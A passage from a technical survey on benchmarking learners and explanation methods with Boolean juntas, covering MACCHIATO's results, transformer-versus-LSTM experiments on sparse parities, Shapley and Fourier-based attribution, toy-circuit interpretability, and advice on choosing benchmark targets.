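| 9 | 15 / 20 | 32,768 | 10 | 55.0% | 60.6% | 57.1% | 57.7% |
| 10 | 8 / 20 | all 2²⁰ | 6 | 72.3% | 91.8% | no result | 100% |
| 11 | 10 / 21 | all 2²¹ | 8 | 70.8% | 90.4% | no result | 100% |

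MACCHIATO wins configurations 6 to 9, and Espresso wins or ties for first in 1 to 5. Espresso did not finish configurations 10 and 11 within three hours, which Ghoukasian and Kratsios present as MACCHIATO's main advantage in scale. On 23 inputs, MACCHIATO takes about one second and Espresso takes nearly ten minutes. But the training sets in configurations 10 and 11 contain every possible input, so a lookup table would score 100%. In configuration 10, the trained network reached 100% in eight seconds, while MACCHIATO took about 14 minutes to reach 91.8%.

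MACCHIATO does best in configuration 8, where K equals the number of relevant variables. There it reaches about 99%, the ceiling for any learner with 1,000 examples. However, setting K to 8 gives it the size of the junta, and an exhaustive search with the same information would do equally well.

### What the coin flips predict

Most of the first-stage scores follow from the way the targets were drawn. Suppose a learner sees six of the eight variables in a random table. Each setting of those six covers four rows, one for each setting of the two missing variables, and the learner can do no better than predict the more common output among the four. Four fair coin flips split 4–0 with probability 2/16, 3–1 with probability 8/16 and 2–2 with probability 6/16, so the expected accuracy is

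2/16 · 1 + 8/16 · 3/4 + 6/16 · 1/2 = 0.6875

This holds for any two missing variables chosen without looking at the table. Leaving out the two least influential variables raises the figure to about 71%. In five of the seven configurations with eight relevant variables and K = 6, the first stage scored between 69% and 72%.

Configuration 9 gives a sharper check. A stage there receives ten of the 15 variables, so each group covers 32 rows and the expected accuracy is 57%. But each group has only about 32 training examples, with some rows repeated and others missing, so the more common label in those examples is sometimes not the more common one in the whole group. This lowers the expected accuracy to about 55%, which is what MACCHIATO scored.

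MACCHIATO's low score in configuration 5 comes from a shortage of training pairs that differ in only one variable. With m examples on n inputs, the average number of such pairs for a given variable is m²/2ⁿ⁺¹, which is 244 in configuration 3 but slightly less than one in configuration 5. In configuration 5, only about three of the eight relevant variables therefore show any change in the label. A table on so few variables would score about 58% on average, close to MACCHIATO's 60.7%.

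In configuration 3, however, the variables are easy to find. With clean labels and 244 pairs per variable, a learner that kept every variable that ever changes the label would almost certainly have exactly the right eight. It could then fill in the table from 4,000 examples. So MACCHIATO loses to Espresso here because it limits each stage to six variables. The limit saves little computation, since a table on eight variables has only 256 rows.

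The later stages recover part of the loss. When a formula ignores a variable, that variable's influence on the remaining errors is unchanged, while the influence of the variables the formula uses falls from about 0.50 to 0.43 on average. The ignored variables therefore tend to move up the ranking and enter at the next stage.

### The same method on other targets

Ghoukasian and Kratsios tested no parities, ANDs or majorities, so we can only infer the effect of changing the target. The table gives the expected first-stage accuracy when a stage leaves out two relevant variables and there is enough data to determine every variable's influence and the more common output in every group.

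| Target | Two arbitrary variables missing | Two least influential missing |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of eight | 50% | 50% |
| Parity on three, majority on five | 61% | 81% |
| Random table on eight | 68.75% | about 71% |
| Majority of seven | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| AND of eight | 99.6% | 99.6% |

For majority of seven, the two missing votes matter only when the five visible ones split 3–2, as they do in 20 of their 32 settings. In those settings the prediction is right three times in four, so the expected accuracy is 12/32 + 20/32 · 3/4 = 0.844.

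With K = 6, MACCHIATO would make no progress on an eight-variable parity, even with every input in the training set. Every group of inputs would be tied between true and false, and MACCHIATO predicts "false" everywhere when the whole table is tied. This leaves the errors unchanged, and because it breaks ties in influence by position, it picks the same six variables at every later stage. With K = 8 it would learn the parity as easily as a random table. A benchmark of parities would therefore make the choice of K look decisive, while a benchmark of random tables makes a small K look like a moderate disadvantage.

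Influence ranking works especially well on Blum's parity-majority function because the ranking always keeps the three parity variables, which matter most. MACCHIATO should therefore do better on this function than on random tables.

An AND of eight variables would cause a different failure. Each variable's influence is so small that, with about 15 pairs per variable in configuration 8, MACCHIATO would detect a given variable only about one time in nine. MACCHIATO would still score about 99.6%, the same as a constant guess.

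Influences near one half therefore suit this method well when K is at least the number of relevant variables, since every relevant variable is easy to tell from the irrelevant ones. When K is smaller, MACCHIATO has to leave out some relevant variables, and the influences in random tables are too close together to rank reliably. The sixth and seventh largest of eight influences differ by about 0.017 on average, while the estimates in configuration 1 have a typical error of about 0.045, so the choice of which variables to leave out depends partly on chance.

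The theory has the same limitation. The accuracy guarantee assumes that the influences of the selected and rejected variables differ by more than twice the estimation error. The main theorem also requires the errors at each stage to depend only on the variables selected for that stage, so at the first stage K must cover the whole junta, which it does only in Configuration 8.

### The ablation and the trained networks

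Ghoukasian and Kratsios tested whether influence selection helps by replacing it with a random draw of K variables from all the inputs. Accuracy fell in every configuration, for example from 83.8% to 59.5% in configuration 3 and from 99.3% to 53.8% in configuration 8.

But a random draw of six from 15 inputs contains only 3.2 relevant variables on average, so the experiment mainly shows that excluding irrelevant variables helps, not that ranking the relevant ones does. A better control would choose at random among the variables whose estimated influence is above zero. At the first stage, this control should score only two or three points lower than ranking on random tables, but it would score about 20 points lower on the parity-majority function.

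The comparison with trained networks depends on the networks' shape as well as on the target. Each trained network had the same depth and layer widths as the compiled circuit for the same seed. If MACCHIATO stops after M stages, the last two hidden layers have 2M units and M units. In configuration 8, one stage should fit all the training data, so these layers would have two units and one unit. Such a narrow network is hard to train, so its score of 72.7% may be a poor guide to how ordinary networks would perform. All the trained networks also used the same learning rate and no weight decay.

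*Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (2026), another study of learned circuits, uses a different target distribution and score. It draws its targets from written formulas, trains on the whole truth table, and counts a prediction as correct only if every row is correct. Configuration 8 would look different under this score. Its training data lacks about five of the 256 rows, and a learner has to guess each of them, so even a learner that has identified the relevant variables would get the whole table right for only about one target in eleven.

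### Transformers against LSTMs

In 2022, Bhattamishra and colleagues asked why transformers do so well in practice when LSTMs beat them on many formal languages, including parity. They trained both on bit strings of fixed length and searched over depth, width and learning rate for each. The parity experiments used 30,000 training examples. When they added label noise, they left the test labels clean.

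| Target | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 40 bits | fail | learn it easily |
| Parity of 4 bits among 40 | learn it | near 50% |
| The same parity, 5–20% label noise | learn it | near 50% |
| Majority of 5 bits among 50 to 200, 10–30% noise | near-perfect | below 75% on longer inputs |
| One bit among 100 to 700, 10–30% noise | near-perfect | below 75% on longer inputs |
| Random 5-juntas on 50 bits, 10% noise | perfect on all ten | struggle to pass 75% |

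The winner changes between the first two rows, although both targets are parities. An LSTM reads the string one bit at a time, and for the full parity it only has to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd. For the sparse parity, it also has to learn which four positions matter.

The Mixed Parity test puts both tasks in the same dataset. The first of 30 bits determines whether the label is the parity of the whole string or of four bits. LSTMs scored nearly 100% on the full-parity half and 50% on the sparse half, and transformers did the opposite, so differences in the data or the training procedure can't have caused the reversal.

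The lower rows show that the transformers' advantage on sparse functions doesn't depend on parity. The dictator is the clearest case because a single bit predicts the label. With 700 inputs and 30% label noise, single-variable correlation needs only about 510 examples to find that bit. On noisy random 5-juntas with 50 inputs, it needs about 3,000 examples for a typical truth table. The LSTMs' failures there can't be due to variables that matter only jointly. The LSTMs had memorised the noise, since they reached 100% accuracy on training data that contained wrong labels.

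The claim that transformers do better than LSTMs on sparse functions of fixed-length strings is based on four kinds of target. If Bhattamishra and colleagues had used only random juntas, their result would have looked similar, but nobody could have told whether it extended to parities.

They also concede a good deal:

- For strings of up to 20 bits, both architectures learn both full and sparse parities.
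- Transformers learned every function of three variables among 50 inputs with 10% noise, but did not generalise well with five relevant variables among 100. Bhattamishra and colleagues relate this to the hardness of sparse parities, and they report near-perfect results on majorities of five among as many as 200 inputs.
- On the parity of four bits among 40, transformers could succeed with 2,500 examples but overfitted in every run with 1,000. A search over all sets of four bits needs only 21.
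- Transformers tend towards functions of low sensitivity, but this does not directly explain their success on sparse functions.

Their most important negative result concerns strings of variable length. They inserted a third symbol at random places between the bits. The symbol has no effect on the label, but it shifts the positions of the relevant bits from one example to the next. The transformers' advantage then mostly disappeared. Both architectures learned the shorter strings and failed on the longer ones, and transformers did better only when the length hardly varied. The original gap therefore depends on the relevant variables staying in the same positions, as they do in every standard junta benchmark.

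### Newer tests of the same contrast

*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) repeats the comparison with noise in the inputs instead of the labels. On majorities of five bits out of 20 and out of 40, with modest noise, the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs and came close to the highest possible accuracy. Sparse parities were much harder.

Part of that difference comes from the target functions. If 5% of the input bits are wrong, the best possible accuracy is 91% for majority of five and 80% for parity of five, so each score should be compared with the maximum for its own function. The paper more broadly studies when transformers fail to learn from noisy features, so its results on majority are not a general endorsement of transformers.

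Results from tests of transformers alone are less consistent. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) compares the predictions of several theories with trained models. Sparse AND, OR and parity functions were all learnable on strings like those used in training, as every theory predicts, but the theories' predictions differ for the full parity. Kövér and colleagues found that transformers fail on the full parity and report the same pattern for sparse parities, which is hard to reconcile with the successes elsewhere. Whether transformers can learn sparse parities seems to depend on the details of the experiment.

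The positions of the relevant bits matter too. In one group of tasks in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, the input specifies which two or three bits to use. Transformers could not learn the parity version of this task, even though they had learned parities of fixed positions. This fits the variable-length result from 2022 and suggests that "sparse parity" is too broad a name for a test.

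Theoretical work mostly links difficulty to degree and sensitivity. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) notes that transformers can represent high-degree Boolean functions but have trouble learning them. It also proves a generalisation bound for parity that grows linearly with input length when the model writes out intermediate steps, and exponentially when it doesn't.

*Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (2025) argues that even AND and OR are hard for transformers to learn reliably without training on intermediate steps. Experiments that found these functions easy don't necessarily contradict this, since always guessing false already scores well on an AND of many uniform bits.

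### Learning a whole class of functions in context

*In-context learning* means picking up a rule from examples in the model's input, without changing the model's weights. In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained models on sequences of labelled bit strings, drawing a new function from the same class for every sequence. The distribution of target functions is therefore part of the training data, so a model trained on conjunctions can learn a procedure that works only for conjunctions.

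The table gives accuracy on the last example in a sequence. The feedforward network is trained from scratch on the examples in one sequence. Nearest neighbour copies the label of the most similar example.

| Class | Inputs | Examples | Constant guess | Nearest neighbour | Feedforward network | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions (ANDs) | 28 | 70 | 69.9% | 81.3% | 94.0% | 100% | 100% |
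| DNF formulas with three terms | 28 | 100 | 55.6% | 80.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 95.2% |
| Majority of a subset | 28 | 100 | 55.5% | 67.8% | 84.0% | 91.2% | 91.5% |
| Thresholds with integer weights | 20 | 70 | 51.4% | 70.0% | 90.6% | 84.6% | 86.4% |
| Parity of 2 bits | 10 | 140 | 50.6% | 81.7% | 100% | 51.1% | 53.7% |
| Parity of 3 bits | 20 | 140 | 50.0% | 55.3% | 50.2% | 50.0% | 49.1% |
| Parity of any subset | 20 | 140 | 49.2% | 49.2% | 50.6% | 49.6% | 50.6% |
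| Labels set by nearest neighbour | 10 | 100 | 49.6% | 100% | not tested | 79.1% | 100% |

The ranking changes from row to row. Transformers beat the feedforward network on conjunctions and majorities, but lose to it on integer thresholds and, by 46 points, on parities of two bits. The large gap between transformers and LSTMs in the 2022 experiments appears only in the last row, where the model has to look up the most similar earlier example, a task that suits attention.

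The models failed on parities despite having enough data to identify them. Each sequence had 140 examples. There are only 45 parities of two bits among ten, so ten random examples are enough to identify the right one with 95% confidence. Identifying a parity of three bits among 20 takes 15 examples, and a parity of an arbitrary subset of 20 bits takes 25.

With ten inputs and 140 examples, nearest neighbour does well on parities of two bits because the most similar example often differs from the new one in a single bit, and eight of the ten bits have no effect on the label. With 20 inputs, similar examples are much rarer and the advantage nearly disappears. A designer who tested only ten inputs could easily and mistakenly conclude that nearest neighbour can learn parities.

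The rows also differ in their input distributions. Under uniform inputs, a constant guess would nearly always be right on conjunctions and DNF formulas, so Bhattamishra and colleagues changed the inputs for those classes to balance the labels. This makes the scores more informative, but the conjunction and parity rows then differ in both their functions and their inputs.

Changing only the examples can also reverse a result. A *teaching sequence* is a short list of examples consistent with exactly one function in the class. For a parity of k bits, k well-chosen examples are enough. When every training sequence began with a teaching sequence, transformers labelled the remaining examples almost perfectly, even for sparse parities. Feedforward networks could not generalise from the teaching sequence alone.

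For conjunctions, a transformer trained on teaching sequences did poorly on ordinary random examples, and one trained on random examples gained nothing from a teaching sequence. A transformer trained on a mixture of the two was nearly optimal on both.

Bhattamishra and colleagues also tested the language models of the time, including GPT-4, on conjunctions and majorities, presented as plain text without naming the class. With up to seven input bits, the models did at least as well as nearest neighbour. Each variable in a conjunction is present, negated or absent, so there are only 3⁷ = 2,187 ways to write a conjunction on seven bits, compared with the 2¹²⁸ Boolean functions the researchers cite. A model that tends to try simple rules first therefore faces a much smaller problem than choosing among all Boolean functions.

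*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports that when the examples fitted both a single-bit rule and a majority of three bits, GPT-4 answered new cases by the single-bit rule. It used the majority when only the majority fitted. This preference helps when a benchmark draws single-bit rules (dictators) more often than majorities, but leads to mistakes when the examples fit both rules and the target is a majority.

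## Testing explanation methods on juntas

An explanation method can identify a junta's relevant variables, approximate the function with a few simple terms, or work out how a trained network computes it. The test's designer can check the first two kinds of explanation against the junta's truth table, but not the third, because networks with the same truth table can work differently inside.

Servedio's switch function, in which x₁ selects between the other two variables, requires separate checks of how much variance an explanation captures, which variables it names, and whether it matches the network's computation. An explanation made only of single-variable terms captures half of the function's variance and leaves out x₁. Adding terms for pairs of variables captures all of the variance and names every variable. But even this perfect approximation doesn't show whether the network computes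 the function from the original formula, with two ANDs and an OR, or stores the eight rows of its truth table.

### Relevant to the function or to one prediction

Many explanation methods score each feature by its *Shapley value*, a quantity from game theory. This is how much revealing the feature changes the expected output, averaged over every order of revealing the features. If the unrevealed bits are uniformly random, a variable that the function ignores scores exactly zero.

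Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, computed exact Shapley values for every prediction of all 65,534 nonconstant functions of four variables. They compared these scores with a logical standard, under which a feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output.

This standard is stricter than relevance to the function. For x₁ AND x₂ with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the value of x₁ alone guarantees the output, so x₂ is irrelevant to this prediction although the function depends on it. The Shapley value of x₂ is still 1/8, because revealing x₂ first raises the expected output from 1/4 to 1/2, while revealing it second changes nothing. Marques-Silva and Huang count this as a mismatch, but someone who wants to know which features pushed the prediction up or down might not.

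| Mismatch | Functions with at least one case | Share of all predictions |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.9% | 0.2% |

Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. Their percentages of affected functions look worse than the percentages of affected predictions because a function counts if even one of its 16 predictions is a bad case.

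These figures are effectively for coin-flip tables, and other targets give different ones. On four-variable parity, none of these mismatches can occur, because every prediction depends on all four bits and all four have Shapley values of the same size, 1/8. On an AND, the first mismatch occurs whenever exactly one input is false. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that functions with some of these mismatches exist for every number of variables from three upwards, but that proof doesn't establish how often they will turn up in a sample.

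### What low-order terms can explain

The usual score for an approximation is R², the share of the function's variance that it explains. Different parities are uncorrelated under uniform inputs, so the best approximation of order d keeps the Fourier terms on sets of up to d variables and drops the rest. Its score is

R² = (sum of f̂(S)² over sets of 1 to d variables) / (1 − f̂(∅)²)

The denominator of R² leaves out the constant term, which explains no variance. Majority of five has 70% of its weight on single variables and none on pairs, so its R² is 70% at both order 1 and order 2. In a random table on five variables, each of the 31 nonconstant coefficients has the same expected share of the variance. Fifteen of them are for single variables or pairs, so the expected R² at order 2 is 15/31, or 48%. AND of five also has an order-2 R² of 48%, because its nonconstant coefficients all explain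 equal shares of the variance.

| Target | R² at order 1 | R² at order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DNF formula, five terms of three variables | 35% | 74% |
| Majority of five | 70% | 70% |
| Random decision tree, four levels | 27% | 67% |
| Random table on five variables | 16% | 48% |
| AND of five | 16% | 48% |
| Staircase on seven variables | 10% | 21% |
| Random table on eight variables | 3% | 14% |
| Parity on three, majority on five | 0 | 0 |
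| Parity of three or more | 0 | 0 |

(The DNF and decision tree rows divide average weights, so individual draws will differ.)

These are upper limits that assume the explainer estimates every term perfectly. A paper that tests a pairwise explainer on DNF formulas will therefore report a good result, and one that tests it on eight-variable random tables will report a poor one. The designer of the test can work out both results before running anything. The order-2 share also varies more between draws when the random tables are small, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points at k = 5 and 3 points at k = 8.

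The sign of an approximation can predict every row correctly even when its R² is low, as with the linear fit to majority. For a random five-variable table, the sign of the order-2 approximation is right on about five rows in six. For AND, which has the same R², it is right on all 31 false rows, but the approximation is exactly zero on the one true row and so gives no prediction there. A benchmark should report which rows an explanation gets wrong as well as its R².

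Two papers could test the same explainer on the same random juntas and report very different scores because they replace masked features with different values. To explain one prediction, many methods mask some of the features and see how the output changes. If masking flips a bit, the explained function has the junta's coefficients up to sign, and the table above applies. If masking sets the bit to 0, masking a bit that is already 0 has no effect. A random input to an eight-variable truth table has four relevant 1s on average, so the method typically explains a random truth table on about four variables. Averaged over the inputs where masking can change the output, the order-2 ceiling rises from 14% to about 65%.

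### Synthetic functions for interaction methods

Recent methods look for interactions between features in large language models, where there are too many possible sets of features to list. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a few Fourier coefficients on small sets dominate the model's response to masking. Its algorithm picks masks that sort the coefficients into bins by a random linear rule. When one coefficient dominates its bin, an error-correcting code identifies that coefficient's set of features.

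In their experiments, the code guarantees recovery only for sets of up to five features, and the algorithm sorts the coefficients into 256 bins three times. They tested the algorithm on film reviews and two question-answering datasets with up to about 1,000 features, where its R² was up to 20% higher than that of single-feature methods. They also warn that it can fail when the function isn't sparse.

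With juntas, we can work out when that happens. A parity has only one nonconstant coefficient, which always has a bin to itself. A parity of five out of a thousand features is therefore an ideal case for SPEX, even though a pairwise explainer scores zero on it. The guarantee does not cover a parity of eight features.

A random table on eight variables has up to 256 coefficients of similar size. Because the sorting rule is linear, either every coefficient gets its own bin, which happens with probability 29%, or every occupied bin receives at least two. Over three attempts, the chance of separating them at least once is 64%. For a random table on 15 variables, every occupied bin receives at least 128 coefficients. SPEX would fail on these targets because they have too many large coefficients, even though only 15 of the thousand features matter.

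*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of model calls by about a factor of ten. It fits gradient-boosted decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and reads the interactions off the trees. This relies on a hierarchy, in which large coefficients on big sets come with large coefficients on their subsets. To test this, Butler and colleagues listed the largest coefficients from 20 samples of a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. For each set on the list, on average more than 80% of its subsets with one feature fewer were also listed. However, they used SPEX to find those coefficients, so the evidence comes from functions that SPEX could fit well.

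For a random table on eight variables, the same measure gives about 12% for the 32 largest coefficients, because the size of one coefficient barely helps predict the size of another. A benchmark of random juntas would therefore test ProxySPEX on functions that lack the structure it exploits, even though nearly all of these functions have leap complexity 1.

Butler and colleagues tested this limit directly with two synthetic recipes. Both start with ten random sets of five features.

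- **Complete hierarchy.** Every subset of the ten sets gets a random coefficient between −1 and 1. If the sets don't overlap, orders 1 and 2 explain 48% of the variance on average, exactly as in a random five-variable table.
- **Peak.** Only the ten full sets get coefficients. Orders 1 and 2 explain nothing, and the leap complexity is 5 if the sets don't overlap.

On the complete hierarchy, boosted trees did far better than a sparse linear model, a random forest and a neural network. They did poorly on the peak function, as expected for a greedy learner when the function has no first-order signal. If Butler and colleagues had published only one of these tests, readers would have formed a favorable or unfavorable view of tree-based explanation depending on which one it was.

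### Benchmarks built from ANDs

Researchers who estimate Shapley interactions, which extend Shapley values to sets of features, mostly draw their test functions another way, as *sums of unanimity games*. A unanimity game is an AND of some set of features, equal to 1 when all of them are present and 0 otherwise. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) adds up 50 of these games, each with a random weight between 0 and 1 and a random set of at most four features. It leaves the same two features out of every set. The exact interactions of such a sum are easy to compute, even with many features.

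This recipe produces functions with very strong low-order terms. If we code "present" as +1, all the Fourier coefficients of a unanimity game have the same sign. The weights are also positive, so the single-feature coefficients of overlapping games add up instead of cancelling. With 15 features, terms of orders 1 and 2 explain about 95% of the variance on average if every allowed set is equally likely, and about 98% if every set size is equally likely.

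The benchmark collection *shapiq* (2024) raises the largest set size to 15 or 25 in some of its games. When masks are drawn uniformly, these larger sets add little high-order weight, because an AND of 15 features is true on one mask in 32,768. But estimators often make every mask size equally likely. With 15 features, they then draw the full mask one time in 16, so long ANDs matter much more.

"Order" in these benchmarks therefore means the size of an AND, not the size of a parity. A parity of five variables is a single Fourier term, but writing it as a weighted sum of ANDs takes 32 terms with weights of up to 32 in absolute value. Summing a few dozen random ANDs with weights below 1 will practically never produce such a parity.

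Banzhaf and Shapley values, two popular attribution scores, usually agree, but they can also differ on parities. Butler and colleagues list formulas for computing attribution scores from Fourier coefficients. The Banzhaf value of a feature, which averages its effect over all masks equally, is −2 times its first-order coefficient, so it is zero for every parity of two or more features. The Shapley value also uses the coefficients of larger sets containing the feature, but only sets of odd size. If masking flips bits, each feature in a parity of five has a Shapley value of size 2/5, while each feature in a parity of four has zero. A designer who tested only parities of odd size could conclude that Shapley values find parity variables and Banzhaf values don't.

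*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large comparison. It introduces ProxySHAP, which fits boosted trees, computes their interactions exactly, and optionally estimates a correction for the trees' errors. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, often by orders of magnitude.

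The correction helps with single features and, in small problems, with pairs, but it can make estimates worse for larger interactions. With n features, its variance bound for interactions of order k grows as n^(k−1) divided by the number of masks, so with 50 features, going from pairs to triples multiplies the bound by 50. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features.

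They also acknowledge that many of the models they explain are boosted trees, which may favour a tree-based explainer. In response, they point to results on other models, including neural networks, and on sums of unanimity games, where ProxySHAP kept its lead. The neural networks are a reasonable check on this bias, but the unanimity games are a weak one. Thies and colleagues write a tree as a sum of terms, one for each leaf, and each term equals 1 when certain features are present and others are absent. A unanimity game is such a term with no features required to be absent. A parity of eight features would be a harder test, because a single tree needs 256 leaves to represent it.

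### AND gates in toy networks

Researchers who study circuits inside networks also like ANDs, partly because a single ReLU neuron can compute the AND of two bits, as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), but not their exclusive-or.

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) proposes that networks compute with *feature channels*, which are groups of neurons that all receive the inputs of one logical operation. For example, to compute x₃ AND x₆, the network gives both inputs positive weights on the same few neurons, and each of these neurons computes the AND. Other operations use other groups, which may overlap slightly.

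The work later titled *Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability* trained small networks, mostly with one hidden layer, on DNF formulas with and without negations, ORs of formulas, ANDs of ORs and a simple vision task. In several cases, the whole computation could be read from the signs of the weights, without looking at activations. These sign patterns occurred much more often than chance would predict. As the formulas grew, the network ran out of room for separate channels and its accuracy fell sharply.

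*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) tests whether training finds the sparse circuits that theorists had designed, in which each neuron is connected to only a few inputs. The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and had to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, or 4,950 ANDs. Exactly three inputs were 1 at a time.

The trained network instead connected every neuron to every input. Each weight took one of two values, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, apparently at random. For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to the signs of their two weights. The output layer adds the groups with matching signs and subtracts the groups with opposite signs. With a small positive bias, this gives the AND exactly, apart from noise from the other inputs, which averages out over many neurons. The network used this design even when it had enough neurons to give each AND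 its own.

Newgas shows that the same hidden layer can produce any two-input truth table if the output layer combines the four groups differently, although the error grows quickly with the number of inputs. The choice of AND is therefore less restrictive than it looks. The sparse inputs are a bigger limitation. A uniformly random string of 100 bits has about 50 active inputs, but the network began to learn cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs together, with about ten or more active.

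Sparse inputs also make some functions hard to tell apart. With three active inputs out of 100, a parity of five variables equals their OR on 99.4% of inputs. A network that had learned only the OR would compute the parity almost perfectly, and a correct description of its circuit would describe the OR. Neither project tested parities of many variables or coin-flip tables, so their findings are evidence about short formulas, not random juntas.

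### Why the truth table doesn't identify the circuit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks on two-input gates and listed every explanation that met the field's usual criteria. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed exclusive-or perfectly. They found 85 parts of it that each still computed exclusive-or with the rest of the network removed.

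These subnetworks had an average of about 536 possible interpretations each. An interpretation assigns every neuron a logic gate that is consistent with its activations. Suppose a neuron's activation is the number of its two inputs that are on. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we put the cutoff at 1.5. Both gates fit the data, and the choices for each neuron multiply to give many interpretations of the whole subnetwork.

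They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for exclusive-or and looking for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. To test a place, they changed its activations and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training on more gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates.

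These counts depend on permissive criteria. A subnetwork with one spare connection counts as a separate explanation, and it can pass the test without any account of why the rest of the network is there. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would account for the excluded parts. They doubt that preferring the simplest circuit would be enough, and in their experiments it didn't single out one explanation.

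Trained networks that behave identically can also differ in measurable ways. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to track the parity of a bit string as they read it, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then copied the activations of a few hidden units from a run on one string into a run on another, and checked whether the output switched to the parity that the copied units should carry. The smallest set that worked more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

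They found similar differences between language models that differed only in their random seed. The size depends partly on the chosen threshold, and it sometimes changed during training while accuracy stayed the same.

He and colleagues also construct a recurrent network and a feedforward chain that give every output the same probability on every input. No number of input-output tests can distinguish them, but recording one internal unit about 17 times does so at odds of 20 to 1. Interventions can therefore settle a precise claim, such as "some set of at most two units carries the parity". In live tests on language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, they certified 220 of 223 claims. The number of interventions needed grows as the inverse square of the gap between the best set's success rate and the threshold, so borderline claims need many more.

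How a benchmark draws its functions affects what an explanation method can find. A random truth table on eight variables rarely has a short description, so even a perfect explanation of a network trained on it would be about as long as the table itself. A function drawn as a DNF formula or a decision tree has a short description, but the network may not learn to compute the function that way.

In *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) compare two networks that fit the data equally well: one computes a function directly, and the other first computes useful intermediate variables. They prove that if training favours solutions with the lowest total Fourier degree across their stages, the direct solution is never worse for a single task. Computing intermediate variables can be better only when several tasks share them.

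Most junta benchmarks train each network on one target. If the designer drew that target from a formula, an explanation that describes a circuit different from the formula may still be correct. Only experiments on the trained network can show whether the explanation is correct.

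## Designing the benchmark and wording its result

The designer of a junta benchmark should start from the claim they hope to publish, because it determines which functions the test needs. Claiming that method A finds variables that matter only jointly requires functions without first-order signal. Claiming that method A tolerates wrong labels better than method B requires both parities and random tables, because label noise affects them very differently.

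Research on the satisfiability problem shows what can go wrong otherwise. The problem is to decide whether any setting of the variables makes a logical formula true. The formula is an AND of clauses, and each clause is an OR of variables or their negations. According to Cook and Mitchell's *Finding Hard Instances of the Satisfiability Problem* (1997), Goldberg showed in 1979 that a standard search procedure solves one family of random formulas quickly on average. In 1983 Franco and Paull traced this success to the formulas, because a fixed number of random guesses almost always includes a solution to a large formula from that family.

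Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, showed that random formulas can be hard with the right distribution and settings. With three variables in every clause, the hardest formulas have about 4.3 clauses per variable. Cook and Mitchell report that most earlier experiments had used ratios in the easy region, so they gave little evidence of how good the solvers were.

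### Choose targets that could reverse the ranking

The designer should work out in advance which method ought to win on each family of targets and, for each method, include at least one family that favours it. If the calculations predict a tie on every family, the benchmark can't support a ranking.

The *NK landscape*, used in optimisation research, is closely related to the random junta. It scores a string of bits by adding one contribution per bit, which is looked up in a table of random numbers using the values of that bit and a few others, its neighbours. Pelikan (2008), in *Analysis of Estimation of Distribution Algorithms and Genetic Algorithms on NK Landscapes*, compared several algorithms on 600,000 landscapes with two to six neighbours per bit. The most elaborate algorithm, which learns a model of how the bits depend on each other, lost to simpler ones when there were few neighbours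 and beat them all when there were more. A test with only two or only six neighbours per bit would have given a clear but misleading winner.

Varying a single parameter may still miss a whole kind of difficulty. Smith and Smith, in *An Examination of Tunable, Random Search Landscapes*, point out that NK landscapes cover only a small part of the functions with the same number of bits and neighbours. Using Fourier analysis, they concluded that even a broader version of the NK model is unlikely to produce functions that seriously challenge algorithms that combine parts of good solutions. Finding the best string is NP-complete with two or more neighbours, but this is a worst-case result, and *An Analysis of Phase Transition in NK Landscapes* (2011) warns against concluding from it that random landscapes are hard in practice. The test suite in *A Flexible and Generic Approach for Explainable Landscape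 Analysis* (2026) still fills its tables uniformly at random and varies the number of neighbours to change the difficulty.

### Measure every function before training

The next step is to compute the Fourier coefficients of each finished truth table and record its degree profile, influences, output bias and leap complexity. Each coefficient is best kept as a whole-number sum over the rows, without dividing by 2ᵏ, so that rounding can't make a zero coefficient nonzero.

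To find the leap, we start with L = 1 and an empty list of known variables. We look for a set with a nonzero coefficient that contains at least one and at most L unknown variables, add its variables to the list, and repeat. If this reaches every relevant variable, the leap is at most L. If no such set remains before then, we raise L by one and start again. It also helps to record the smallest nonzero first-order coefficient, since a small sample may be too small to detect it.

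These measurements catch errors in the generator. In *How Not To Do It*, Gent, Grant and colleagues (1997) describe a program that should have forbidden three of nine combinations of values but forbade only two, because the computer calculated 9 × (3/9) as 2.999… and rounded it down to 2. They hadn't checked the actual proportion, 0.222, which was recorded on every line of their result files.

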